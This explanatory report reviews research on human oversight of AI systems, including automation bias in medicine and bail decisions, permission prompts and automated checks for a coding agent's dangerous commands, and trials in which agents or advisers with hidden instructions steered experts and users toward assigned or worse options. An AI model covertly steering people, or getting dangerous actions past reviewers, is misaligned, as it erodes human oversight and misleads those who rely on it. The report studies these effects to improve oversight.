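Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a case before they can rely on the machine. This did not help. In the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers did not get significantly worse across the four blocks, and from the second block on, they would have done better by keeping those answers.

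Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Confidence in their own initial answers dropped sooner than their trust in the system. This was an exploratory finding, but a simple calculation shows why it could happen. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

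(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 89%

So it is sensible for the doctor to defer to the AI, as long as it really is 96% accurate. Frequent disagreement would suggest that it isn't. The doctor should expect to differ from a 96% accurate AI on about 27% of cases, but from one that is always wrong on 75%. One doctor with ten cases might blame the extra disagreement on a bad day, especially without learning the right answers. A hospital that recorded the first answers of 24 doctors would almost certainly notice disagreement rising from about 30% in the first block to 75% in the last.

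Collecting first answers may therefore be useful even where it doesn't improve anyone's final decision, because it gives the organisation a way to spot a failing system. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to spot one than a doctor seeing one patient at a time.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), most doctors still trusted the AI even though they saw the result of their decision after every case. The participants, recruited online, said they were practising doctors. In the first experiment, 105 of them saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had.

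The doctors treated 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

The doctors' own treatment choices had made the AI look right. If doctors treat a share t of a group, the share that recovers is 0.2 + 0.5t. They treated a larger share of the "highly sensitive" patients, so the formula gives a recovery rate of about 65% for that group and 48% for the rest. A doctor who remembered only how many patients in each group got better would have concluded that the labels worked. To find the mistake, the doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

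In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the other group. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. On average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few to compare with the treated ones.

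Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable for doctors who knew nothing about the disease and had no medical history to consult. Doctors with real patients have other evidence, but those who rarely override an AI will, like those in the study, have few such cases to compare with the ones where they followed it. In the first experiment, doctors' views of the AI's reliability did not predict how they treated patients, so a questionnaire about trust would not have identified those who followed it most.

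### Dangerous commands and a second reviewer

In the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong fairly often. Anthropic tested a rarer event through a research vendor, which hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automated check that has since replaced most permission prompts in its product.

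The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's figures are enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, even though a common argument for keeping a person in the loop is that two reviewers catch more than one. People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16, and a number as low as six would rarely occur by chance. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise. By contrast, the check would have caught 800 of the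 910 commands that the testers approved.

A second reviewer helps most when they know something the first one doesn't. The call workers in Allegheny County could look up records that were not reflected in the faulty score. The testers probably knew less than a developer would, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own code. A developer might recognise the name of an important database or worry more about losing it. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how many of the 116 commands developers would have stopped if they had been working on their own code.

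It also doesn't show how people would behave with the check in place. They might stay more alert because they would see fewer prompts, or relax because they knew the check had already screened the commands. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but the evidence would be stronger if the vendor chose at random when the command appeared, and Anthropic doesn't describe how the vendor chose.

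Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers overrode safe commands, so we can't separate their ability to recognise a dangerous command from their reluctance to interrupt the work. Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

One advantage of an automated reviewer is that its developer can study its mistakes and change it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated reviewer with artificial attacks. After Anthropic used some of them to improve the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

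### Whether the error rates are realistic

Sánchez objects that the AI in the mammography experiment made 12 wrong suggestions in 40, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The same objection applies to most of the other experiments. The table compares the experiments, using the earlier definitions of detection and false override.

| Study | Participants | Task | Wrong outputs | Detection rate | False override rate |
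|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Rating mammograms | 30% | At least 20% to 46%, depending on experience | 18% to 20% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | Diagnosing simulated patients | 36% | 43% | 18% |
| Roser and colleagues | 22 endoscopists | Finding signs of cancer in videos | 15% | 36% | 19% |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 doctors and students | Classifying heart sounds | 10%, rising to 100% | 58% in the last block | 10% to 21% in the first block |
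| Anthropic | 1,053 testers | Approving an agent's commands | One planted command per session | 13.6% | Not reported |

Experiments with a high AI error rate exaggerate how many mistakes get through in practice. If inexperienced radiologists correct 20% of wrong suggestions, they let through 240 errors per 1,000 images when 30% of suggestions are wrong, but only 24 when 3% are. The detection rate itself may be too optimistic, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Radiologists with a better AI might therefore catch fewer than 20% of its mistakes. The lowest detection rate in the table comes from the only experiment that planted a single error per session, though its task and participants were also very different from those in the other experiments.

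False override rates would probably change too. If people kept rejecting 19% of correct outputs when only 3% of outputs were wrong, they would spoil about 184 decisions in every 1,000 and could correct at most 30. Most people would presumably learn to trust such a system more. Override rates therefore depend on how often the AI was wrong in the experiment, and an organisation can't assume that 36% or 58% applies to its own staff.

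Large trials of working systems also show that AI support can bring an overall benefit despite automation bias. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and did not produce more false alarms. Radiologists in the trial may well have followed some of the AI's mistakes, but not enough to cancel out the gains.

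### A risk score in a real court

In a field trial, the researcher doesn't control when the algorithm errs, but the decisions are real. In Imai and colleagues' randomised trial in Dane County, the risk score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions, though there were hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on the same 1,891 cases to test whether the best decisions came from the judge alone, the judge with the score, or the score alone.

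The researchers use the random assignment to solve the selective labels problem. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signed promise. If the judge releases three fewer such people per 100 defendants when the score is available, the judge must have demanded bail unnecessarily from three more. The researchers can therefore measure how the score changed the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

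The researchers found no significant change in the judge's errors of either kind. The score recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge required it from about 25%. The researchers found that following the score in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail, particularly for non-white defendants.

Which system is better overall depends partly on how one weighs unnecessary bail against a missed court date or a new crime. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance. For new violent crime, they favour the judge if unnecessary bail is at least about a third as bad as a missed offender. Below those values, the data don't clearly favour either. The researchers present these results as an illustration of their method until the full data are ready.

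In Ben-Michael and colleagues' data from the trial, the judge overrode the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the judge had seen it. When the judge had not seen it, the decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases, so seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about six percentage points.

This judge had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family, none of which the score used. But when Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the score recommended bail, they found no clear evidence that the judge became better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

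### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, to compare different tasks. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

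The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made it worse (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one research team illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

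Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That fits the mammography study, where the most experienced readers were the most likely to reach the right answer despite a wrong suggestion. This is worrying for oversight because AI systems have improved a lot since 2023 and will more often outperform the people overseeing them. In a later trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

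However, average accuracy weights a missed disaster and a needless override equally. The experiments also varied greatly, and the losses appeared in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks such as writing, people and AI together did somewhat better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

### Explanations, confidence and practice

After the mammography study, Dratsch proposed several safeguards, according to RSNA: showing readers how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers have often tested the first two. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

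Explanations can fail because many are approximations that a second program produces after the AI has given its answer. Sánchez points out that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. A plausible explanation of a wrong answer may make people trust that answer more. Readers need to be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one to benefit from it.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that most experiments never gave people the chance to learn this. They re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical experiment had about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback, and only ten papers included any condition in which participants found out the right answers. When people got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse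 than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the margin of error included zero.

This is promising but far from proven. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study got feedback after every patient and still didn't learn that the labels were meaningless. The two findings are compatible, because learning the correct answer is much more informative than learning that a patient recovered, which might have happened anyway. Similarly, Berger and colleagues argue that feedback helps when it is quick and accurate but may not when it is noisy or late. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether an image showed cancer, so a hospital that wanted staff to learn from feedback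 would probably have to give them old cases with known outcomes.

Confidence scores might work better where they help people choose between their own answer and the AI's. In the endoscopy study, the AI highlighted suspicious areas on the video, sometimes with a steady mark and sometimes with one that came and went. Steady marks accompanied 82% of the changes from a wrong answer to a right one but only 38% of the changes from right to wrong. Displaying a warning about unsteady marks might therefore prevent some mistakes, but Roser and colleagues didn't test this.

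The heart-sound experiment is evidence against relying on cognitive forcing alone, although it tested only one version, with participants who had been told that the AI was 96% accurate. Requiring people to answer first might work better if they also had reason to take their own answer seriously, for example if they had seen their accuracy next to the AI's.

General training about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect doctors from a model's errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

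A more specific remedy is to have people practise on the AI's actual mistakes. In the mammography study, the readers' first ten cases taught them that the system was always right. Training could instead include wrong outputs and reveal them afterwards. Roser and colleagues recommend similar training, with reviews of common failures and simulations that give immediate feedback, but they have not tested it. A proper test would also need correct outputs, because people who had just seen a series of errors might reject everything.

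## Experiments on judgement calls with no single right answer

An analyst studying whether an advice service makes farms more productive must first choose a measure of productivity. Crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar of operating costs are both sensible. If an AI agent suggests the first, the analyst wouldn't be making a mistake by accepting it or by choosing the second instead. The detection rate and the false override rate have no meaning here because there are no wrong outputs to catch.

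In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin argue that decisions with no single right answer, which they call judgement calls, are becoming a larger part of experts' work as AI improves at tasks with checkable answers. Experts may still leave these decisions to the AI, and researchers can measure how often they do.

### Measuring deference without a right answer

Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough, because they might have made the same choice without it. Research on advice often gets round this by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and asking again. Logg and colleagues measured people's reliance on algorithms by how far they moved:

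w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, so w is 0.25. Calculating w doesn't require knowing the true answer, but it does require a numerical question and a person who formed a view before seeing the advice, and many judgement calls have neither.

The alternative is to choose at random which option the AI favours. Let a be the share of people who pick the first option when the AI favours it, and b the share who pick that same option when the AI favours the other one. The effect of the AI's preference is a − b. If the AI favours each option half the time, people will agree with it at a rate of

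½ + (a − b)/2

If the advice had no influence, people would agree with it 50% of the time, however popular one of the options is. Howard and colleagues used the same principle when they attached random verdicts to pairs of faces, although those pairs did have a right answer.

### The farming cooperative trial

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who all worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, published their trial in October 2026. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate a policy's effects from what would have happened anyway. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code.

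The data came from a fictional farming cooperative where about 40% of members had joined its advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it, and needed a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% to justify a rollout. It had not defined productivity. That left four analytical decisions, each of which could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, and then the recommendation.

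For each of the five, a virtual coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to adopt that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, none suspected them.

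Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time in the four analytical decisions. The options in the table come from a data scientist's commentary, *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), and the separate rates come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
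| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between members who joined and those who didn't, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined, or the full membership | 81% |

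By the formula above, 86% agreement corresponds to an effect of 72 percentage points, with a margin of error from 60 to 83. If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions, even though the analysts had formal authority over all of them. In the other 28%, the analysts would have made the same choice either way, and the agent happened to agree with them about half the time.

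Many participants had probably not formed a view when the agent offered one. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position first in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. In 38 cases, the participant had already expressed a preference. Participants switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them and 6% of those where it agreed. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were so few cases, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001).

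One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan for Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different choice on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation. When it favoured rolling out the service, 54% of participants recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.069). They also tested whether the agent's view led people to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and also not significant (P = 0.11). There was little room for disagreement by this stage, because an analyst who had calculated a gain of 6% or 1% already knew whether it was above or below the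 board's threshold.

But the agent had influenced the calculation. The four coin flips for the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The prediction might be less accurate for new participants, since the analysis was unplanned and used at most 50 recommendations. Still, testing only whether people accepted the agent's final recommendation would have missed much of the agent's influence on the outcome.

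### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants explained each of their choices in writing, without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. Of the participants, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

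Confidence in the recommendation also differed little between participants who had followed the agent in all four analytical decisions and those who had gone against it at least once. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group averaged 71 and the second 73.

These answers don't show that anyone was hiding the agent's role. Participants were asked for their reasons, and people who have adopted a colleague's argument will usually give that argument without naming the colleague. Some participants may have been persuaded by the agent and others may have just gone along with it, and the trial results can't distinguish between the two. The trial shows that a written justification is poor evidence of independent judgement, because participants who gave one had often taken both the decision and the reasons from the agent.

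An override log would have shown that participants rejected about 14% of the agent's suggestions, which looks like a modest amount of healthy disagreement. It would not have revealed the agent's influence on the suggestions they accepted. In about five in six of those cases, participants would have chosen the other option if the coin flip had led the agent to suggest it. A code review would have found nothing wrong with these choices, since either option was sound.

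A survey would have been little better, because about half the participants would have said the recommendation was mainly theirs. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

People can also misjudge advice that harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Unlike in the farming task, each decision was designed to have a best option. Some participants consulted an AI adviser with hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight times, yet 76% to 87% of the people who used them called them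 helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for a neutral adviser. A manager who saw only the misaligned adviser's ratings would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### When following the agent is reasonable

People who change their minds after hearing a good argument are not failing at oversight. The agent in the farming trial was honest, both options were defensible, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not the farming business. An analyst with no strong preference between two sound measures loses little by accepting a suggestion. The trial provides no evidence that the analysts would have reached better conclusions by resisting.

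The design also made the agent more one-sided. Its instructions required it to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An agent that made the case for both options might have had much less influence.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The trial used one task with synthetic data, nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of professional experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between experts and beginners.

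The agent also seems to have helped. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analysts had used AI found serious flaws in six of these 11 analyses (55%), compared with three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The gap in flaws is too large to be explained by chance, but the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or approach. The comparison therefore can't show how many flaws the agent prevented.

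*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even though it meant finishing less. Expertise may protect people better against invalid work than against a one-sided case for a valid option, because knowing the field helps them spot an error but doesn't tell them which of two sound methods to prefer. Both studies are too small to settle this.

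The people who rely on an analysis have more to lose than the analyst does. The cooperative's board would have treated the recommendation as an expert's independent judgement and might have kept or ended the service because of a coin flip. If the analyst had named the choices that decided the result, the board could have said which kind of productivity it cared about.

### Several approvals with the same agent behind them

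An agent can have consistent preferences even when nobody assigns it positions. Herdağdelen and colleagues also ran the task with an agent that had no assigned positions. According to KIberblick, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If it had chosen at random, any given combination of five two-way choices would have come up in about 3% of runs.

This is a problem for organisations that ask several people to approve a decision and treat their agreement as independent support. Suppose three analysts work separately on a decision about which unaided analysts would split evenly. All three would choose the same option 25% of the time. If each used an agent that always favoured one option, and followed it 86% of the time as in the trial, all three would agree 64% of the time:

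0.86³ + 0.14³ ≈ 64%

The three signatures would then mostly repeat a single model's preference. This calculation probably overstates the effect for an ordinary agent, because the simulations measure how consistently the agent chooses, not how strongly it would press its choice on a person. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus among teams that use the same model, including AI safety review teams.

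People working without AI are not neutral either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason the teams' results differed. Because those beliefs varied, readers could see their influence in the disagreement between teams. If researchers all use the same AI agent, that disagreement may disappear even though the results still reflect a preference.

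Telling copies of an agent to take different views might not bring the variety back. When the same study gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief, each one's average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. However, agents seem to respond to beliefs they already have. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) first measured agents' beliefs about several topics, then gave them identical numbers described in different ways. The agents confirmed a claim most often when the description fitted their beliefs and least often when it contradicted them.

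Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. No trial like this one has tested either remedy, and having a view first is not always enough, since 60% of participants switched when the agent disagreed.

A team can also check whether the judgement calls change the conclusion. Four decisions with two options each give 16 analyses, which an agent could run quickly. If all 16 show a gain above the board's threshold, it makes little difference who chose the method. If only seven do, the board needs to know that before it reads the recommendation.

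### Advice that fits a stereotype

An average rate of deference can hide large differences between cases. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher.

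The participants in the first two experiments were ordinary citizens, in a setting where citizens can make such decisions. They did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions.

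Researchers can measure this without knowing how good any teacher is. They keep the prediction and the other evidence the same, change only the teacher's background, and compare how often people follow the advice. Judges in Kentucky might have been responding to facts missing from the court records, but in an experiment the two teachers differ only in background.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no greater deference to the algorithm, but it also found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens in training and experience. We can't tell which explanation is right without a comparable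 group of officials from before the scandal.

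## Surveys, interviews and cases on whether people feel able to challenge AI

The volunteers in most of these experiments could disagree with the AI without annoying a manager or risking their job. Workers often have more to lose, and their decisions alone don't show whether they held back an objection, so researchers, unions and journalists have asked them.

### What people may mean by "I can't override it"

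A nurse who says she can't override a system could mean that hospital rules forbid it, that the software provides no way to do it, that her manager would hold it against her, or that she doesn't trust her own judgement enough to contradict the system. Each problem has a different remedy, but surveys often cover all of them with a single question.

| What the person needs | A question that would isolate it | What would help if it is missing |
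|---|---|---|
| Permission | Do the rules allow you to reject this output? | A change of policy |
| A working control | Can you change the output yourself before it takes effect? | A change to the software |
| No expected penalty | If you rejected an output that proved to be right, would anyone hold it against you? | Different targets, or a different response from managers |
| Enough trust in one's own judgement | When you disagree with the system, how often do you think you are right? | Training, better information about the case, feedback |

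People may have permission to override a model and a control for doing so, but be discouraged from using it or be unable to tell whether a score is plausible. Advisers in Poland's job centres had formal permission and an on-screen control, but some of their managers discouraged them from using it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores and weren't sure how to use them.

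An organisation should want all its overseers to have permission to override the AI, a control for doing so and no fear of punishment, but not all of them to feel confident about contradicting it. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI has good reason to hesitate, so a survey in which everyone felt confident could be a bad sign.

### Measuring whether people feel safe to object

Psychologists studied the fear of speaking up long before they studied AI. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Amy Edmondson (1999) defined *psychological safety* as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake, asking for help or contradicting a colleague. She measured it by asking members of 51 teams at a manufacturing company how accurately seven statements described their team, including that the team often holds mistakes against people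 and that members can bring up difficult problems. The researcher reverses the scores for the negative statements and averages the answers. The researcher must also check that members of the same team answer alike, because psychological safety describes a team and not one person's temperament.

In an earlier study of hospital units, Edmondson found more recorded medication errors in units with better leadership, probably because nurses there were more willing to report errors, not because they made more of them. Similarly, if a hospital persuades its staff that they can safely report an AI system's wrong outputs, reports may rise even though the system has not become worse.

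There appears to be no established, validated scale for whether people feel able to challenge an AI system's outputs. Edmondson's scale only partly fits because it covers relations between colleagues. A team may discuss its mistakes openly and still have a manager who measures how often each member agrees with the software. Researchers have validated scales for trust in automation, but someone can distrust a system and still be afraid to override it. Researchers could adapt Edmondson's statements, but they would need to show that the answers predict behaviour, for instance that people who say they feel free to object also report more deliberately planted errors.

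### What nurses report

Much of the evidence on whether people feel able to challenge AI comes from nurses. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. The best-known result is that 29% of nurses can't override AI. The union's own *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) contributed to this version by giving 29% as the share of nurses who could not override the system when they disagreed with it, without limiting the figure to a particular group of nurses.

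According to the union's press release, the 29% covers only nurses in facilities that use devices to capture images and sound from patients, and concerns outputs such as pain scores and wound assessments. In facilities that use scores to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores. The release doesn't give the number of nurses in either group. If a quarter of respondents worked in facilities with the image and sound devices, the 29% would be about 170 people, or 7% of all respondents.

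The nurses said they were "unable" to change these outputs. That could mean the software had no option for it, the rules didn't allow it, or a manager would have refused. So the survey is better evidence that some nurses lack the authority or means to override an output than that they are afraid to do so.

Nurses also said they often disagreed with the outputs. Half of respondents said their employer used algorithms to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of these nurses, 69% (roughly 800 people) said their own assessments did not match the computer's. Among the much smaller group whose employers used automated handover reports, 48% said the reports did not match their assessment. The survey doesn't establish who was right, or how often those who disagreed raised an objection.

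The union ran this survey among its own members and used the results to call for an immediate pause on AI in health care. Members who dislike the technology may have been more likely to reply. The answers are evidence that some nurses can't change the outputs they work with, but we can't use the percentages as estimates for American nurses in general.

In Scientific American's 2026 article *AI enters the exam room*, Nevada nurse Adam Hart described a dispute with a colleague over an AI alert. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with very low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse, who was directing the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. He saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys might not cope with the fluid, which could then build up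 in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the order, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

The software had only raised an alert, but hospital protocol required staff to act on it, and a more senior colleague treated Hart's objection as defiance. Hart was confident because he had seen something the alert did not account for, but he still depended on a doctor happening to walk past. This is Hart's account. The hospital declined to discuss the case, though a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

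Nurses at UC Davis Health in California jointly raised doubts about the hospital's plan to put a wearable sensor called BioButton on patients in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion before the launch. She felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. After a pilot of about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. That result supported the nurses' doubts, though the hospital doesn't attribute its decision to their objections.

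Some nurses fear punishment for how they do their work, though not always for overriding an output. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses on Kaiser Permanente's advice lines said managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes. One nurse, who remained anonymous for fear of retribution, worried about her monthly performance score, so she cut short a conversation with a woman who had just learned that she was dying. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance. A union steward who had accompanied colleagues to evaluation meetings said she had not seen anyone fired for long calls, but nurses who expect a reprimand may still change what they do.

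Complaints about AI scheduling show the lack of a working control more clearly. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises a Wired investigation of Timpani, a tool that the hospital chain HCA uses at about 130 of its 190 locations. One nurse said she had requested 50 particular shifts over four months and the software had given her different ones more than half the time. Nurses said they now spent more time trading shifts and appealing against schedules. HCA says nursing leaders make the final decisions. Both accounts could be true if leaders are allowed to change schedules but rarely do. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse who spends a week looking for somebody able to override the scheduling system, but she is a fictional composite of nurses' experiences and shouldn't count as another case.

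Rank probably matters too. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, an emergency doctor at Kaiser says they routinely correct the notes an AI tool writes and often want to delete much of what it suggests about diagnosis and treatment. The doctor asked for anonymity because of Kaiser's media policies, and didn't describe any fear of changing the notes. Correcting a draft before signing it is a normal part of a doctor's job, whereas a nurse who rejects an alert may also have to oppose a protocol and a superior.

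### Surveys of managers and other workers

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered *algorithmic management*, the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Nearly two thirds of managers whose firms used these tools had at least one concern about whether the tools were trustworthy. The most common concern, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when the software led to a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not easily follow the software's logic.

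Both concerns could make people less willing to object. A manager who can't follow a tool's reasoning has little basis for disputing it, and one who doesn't know who will be blamed may prefer not to put their name to a different decision. However, managers with these concerns may still be able to challenge the tools, and they may see the tools differently from the workers whom the software evaluates.

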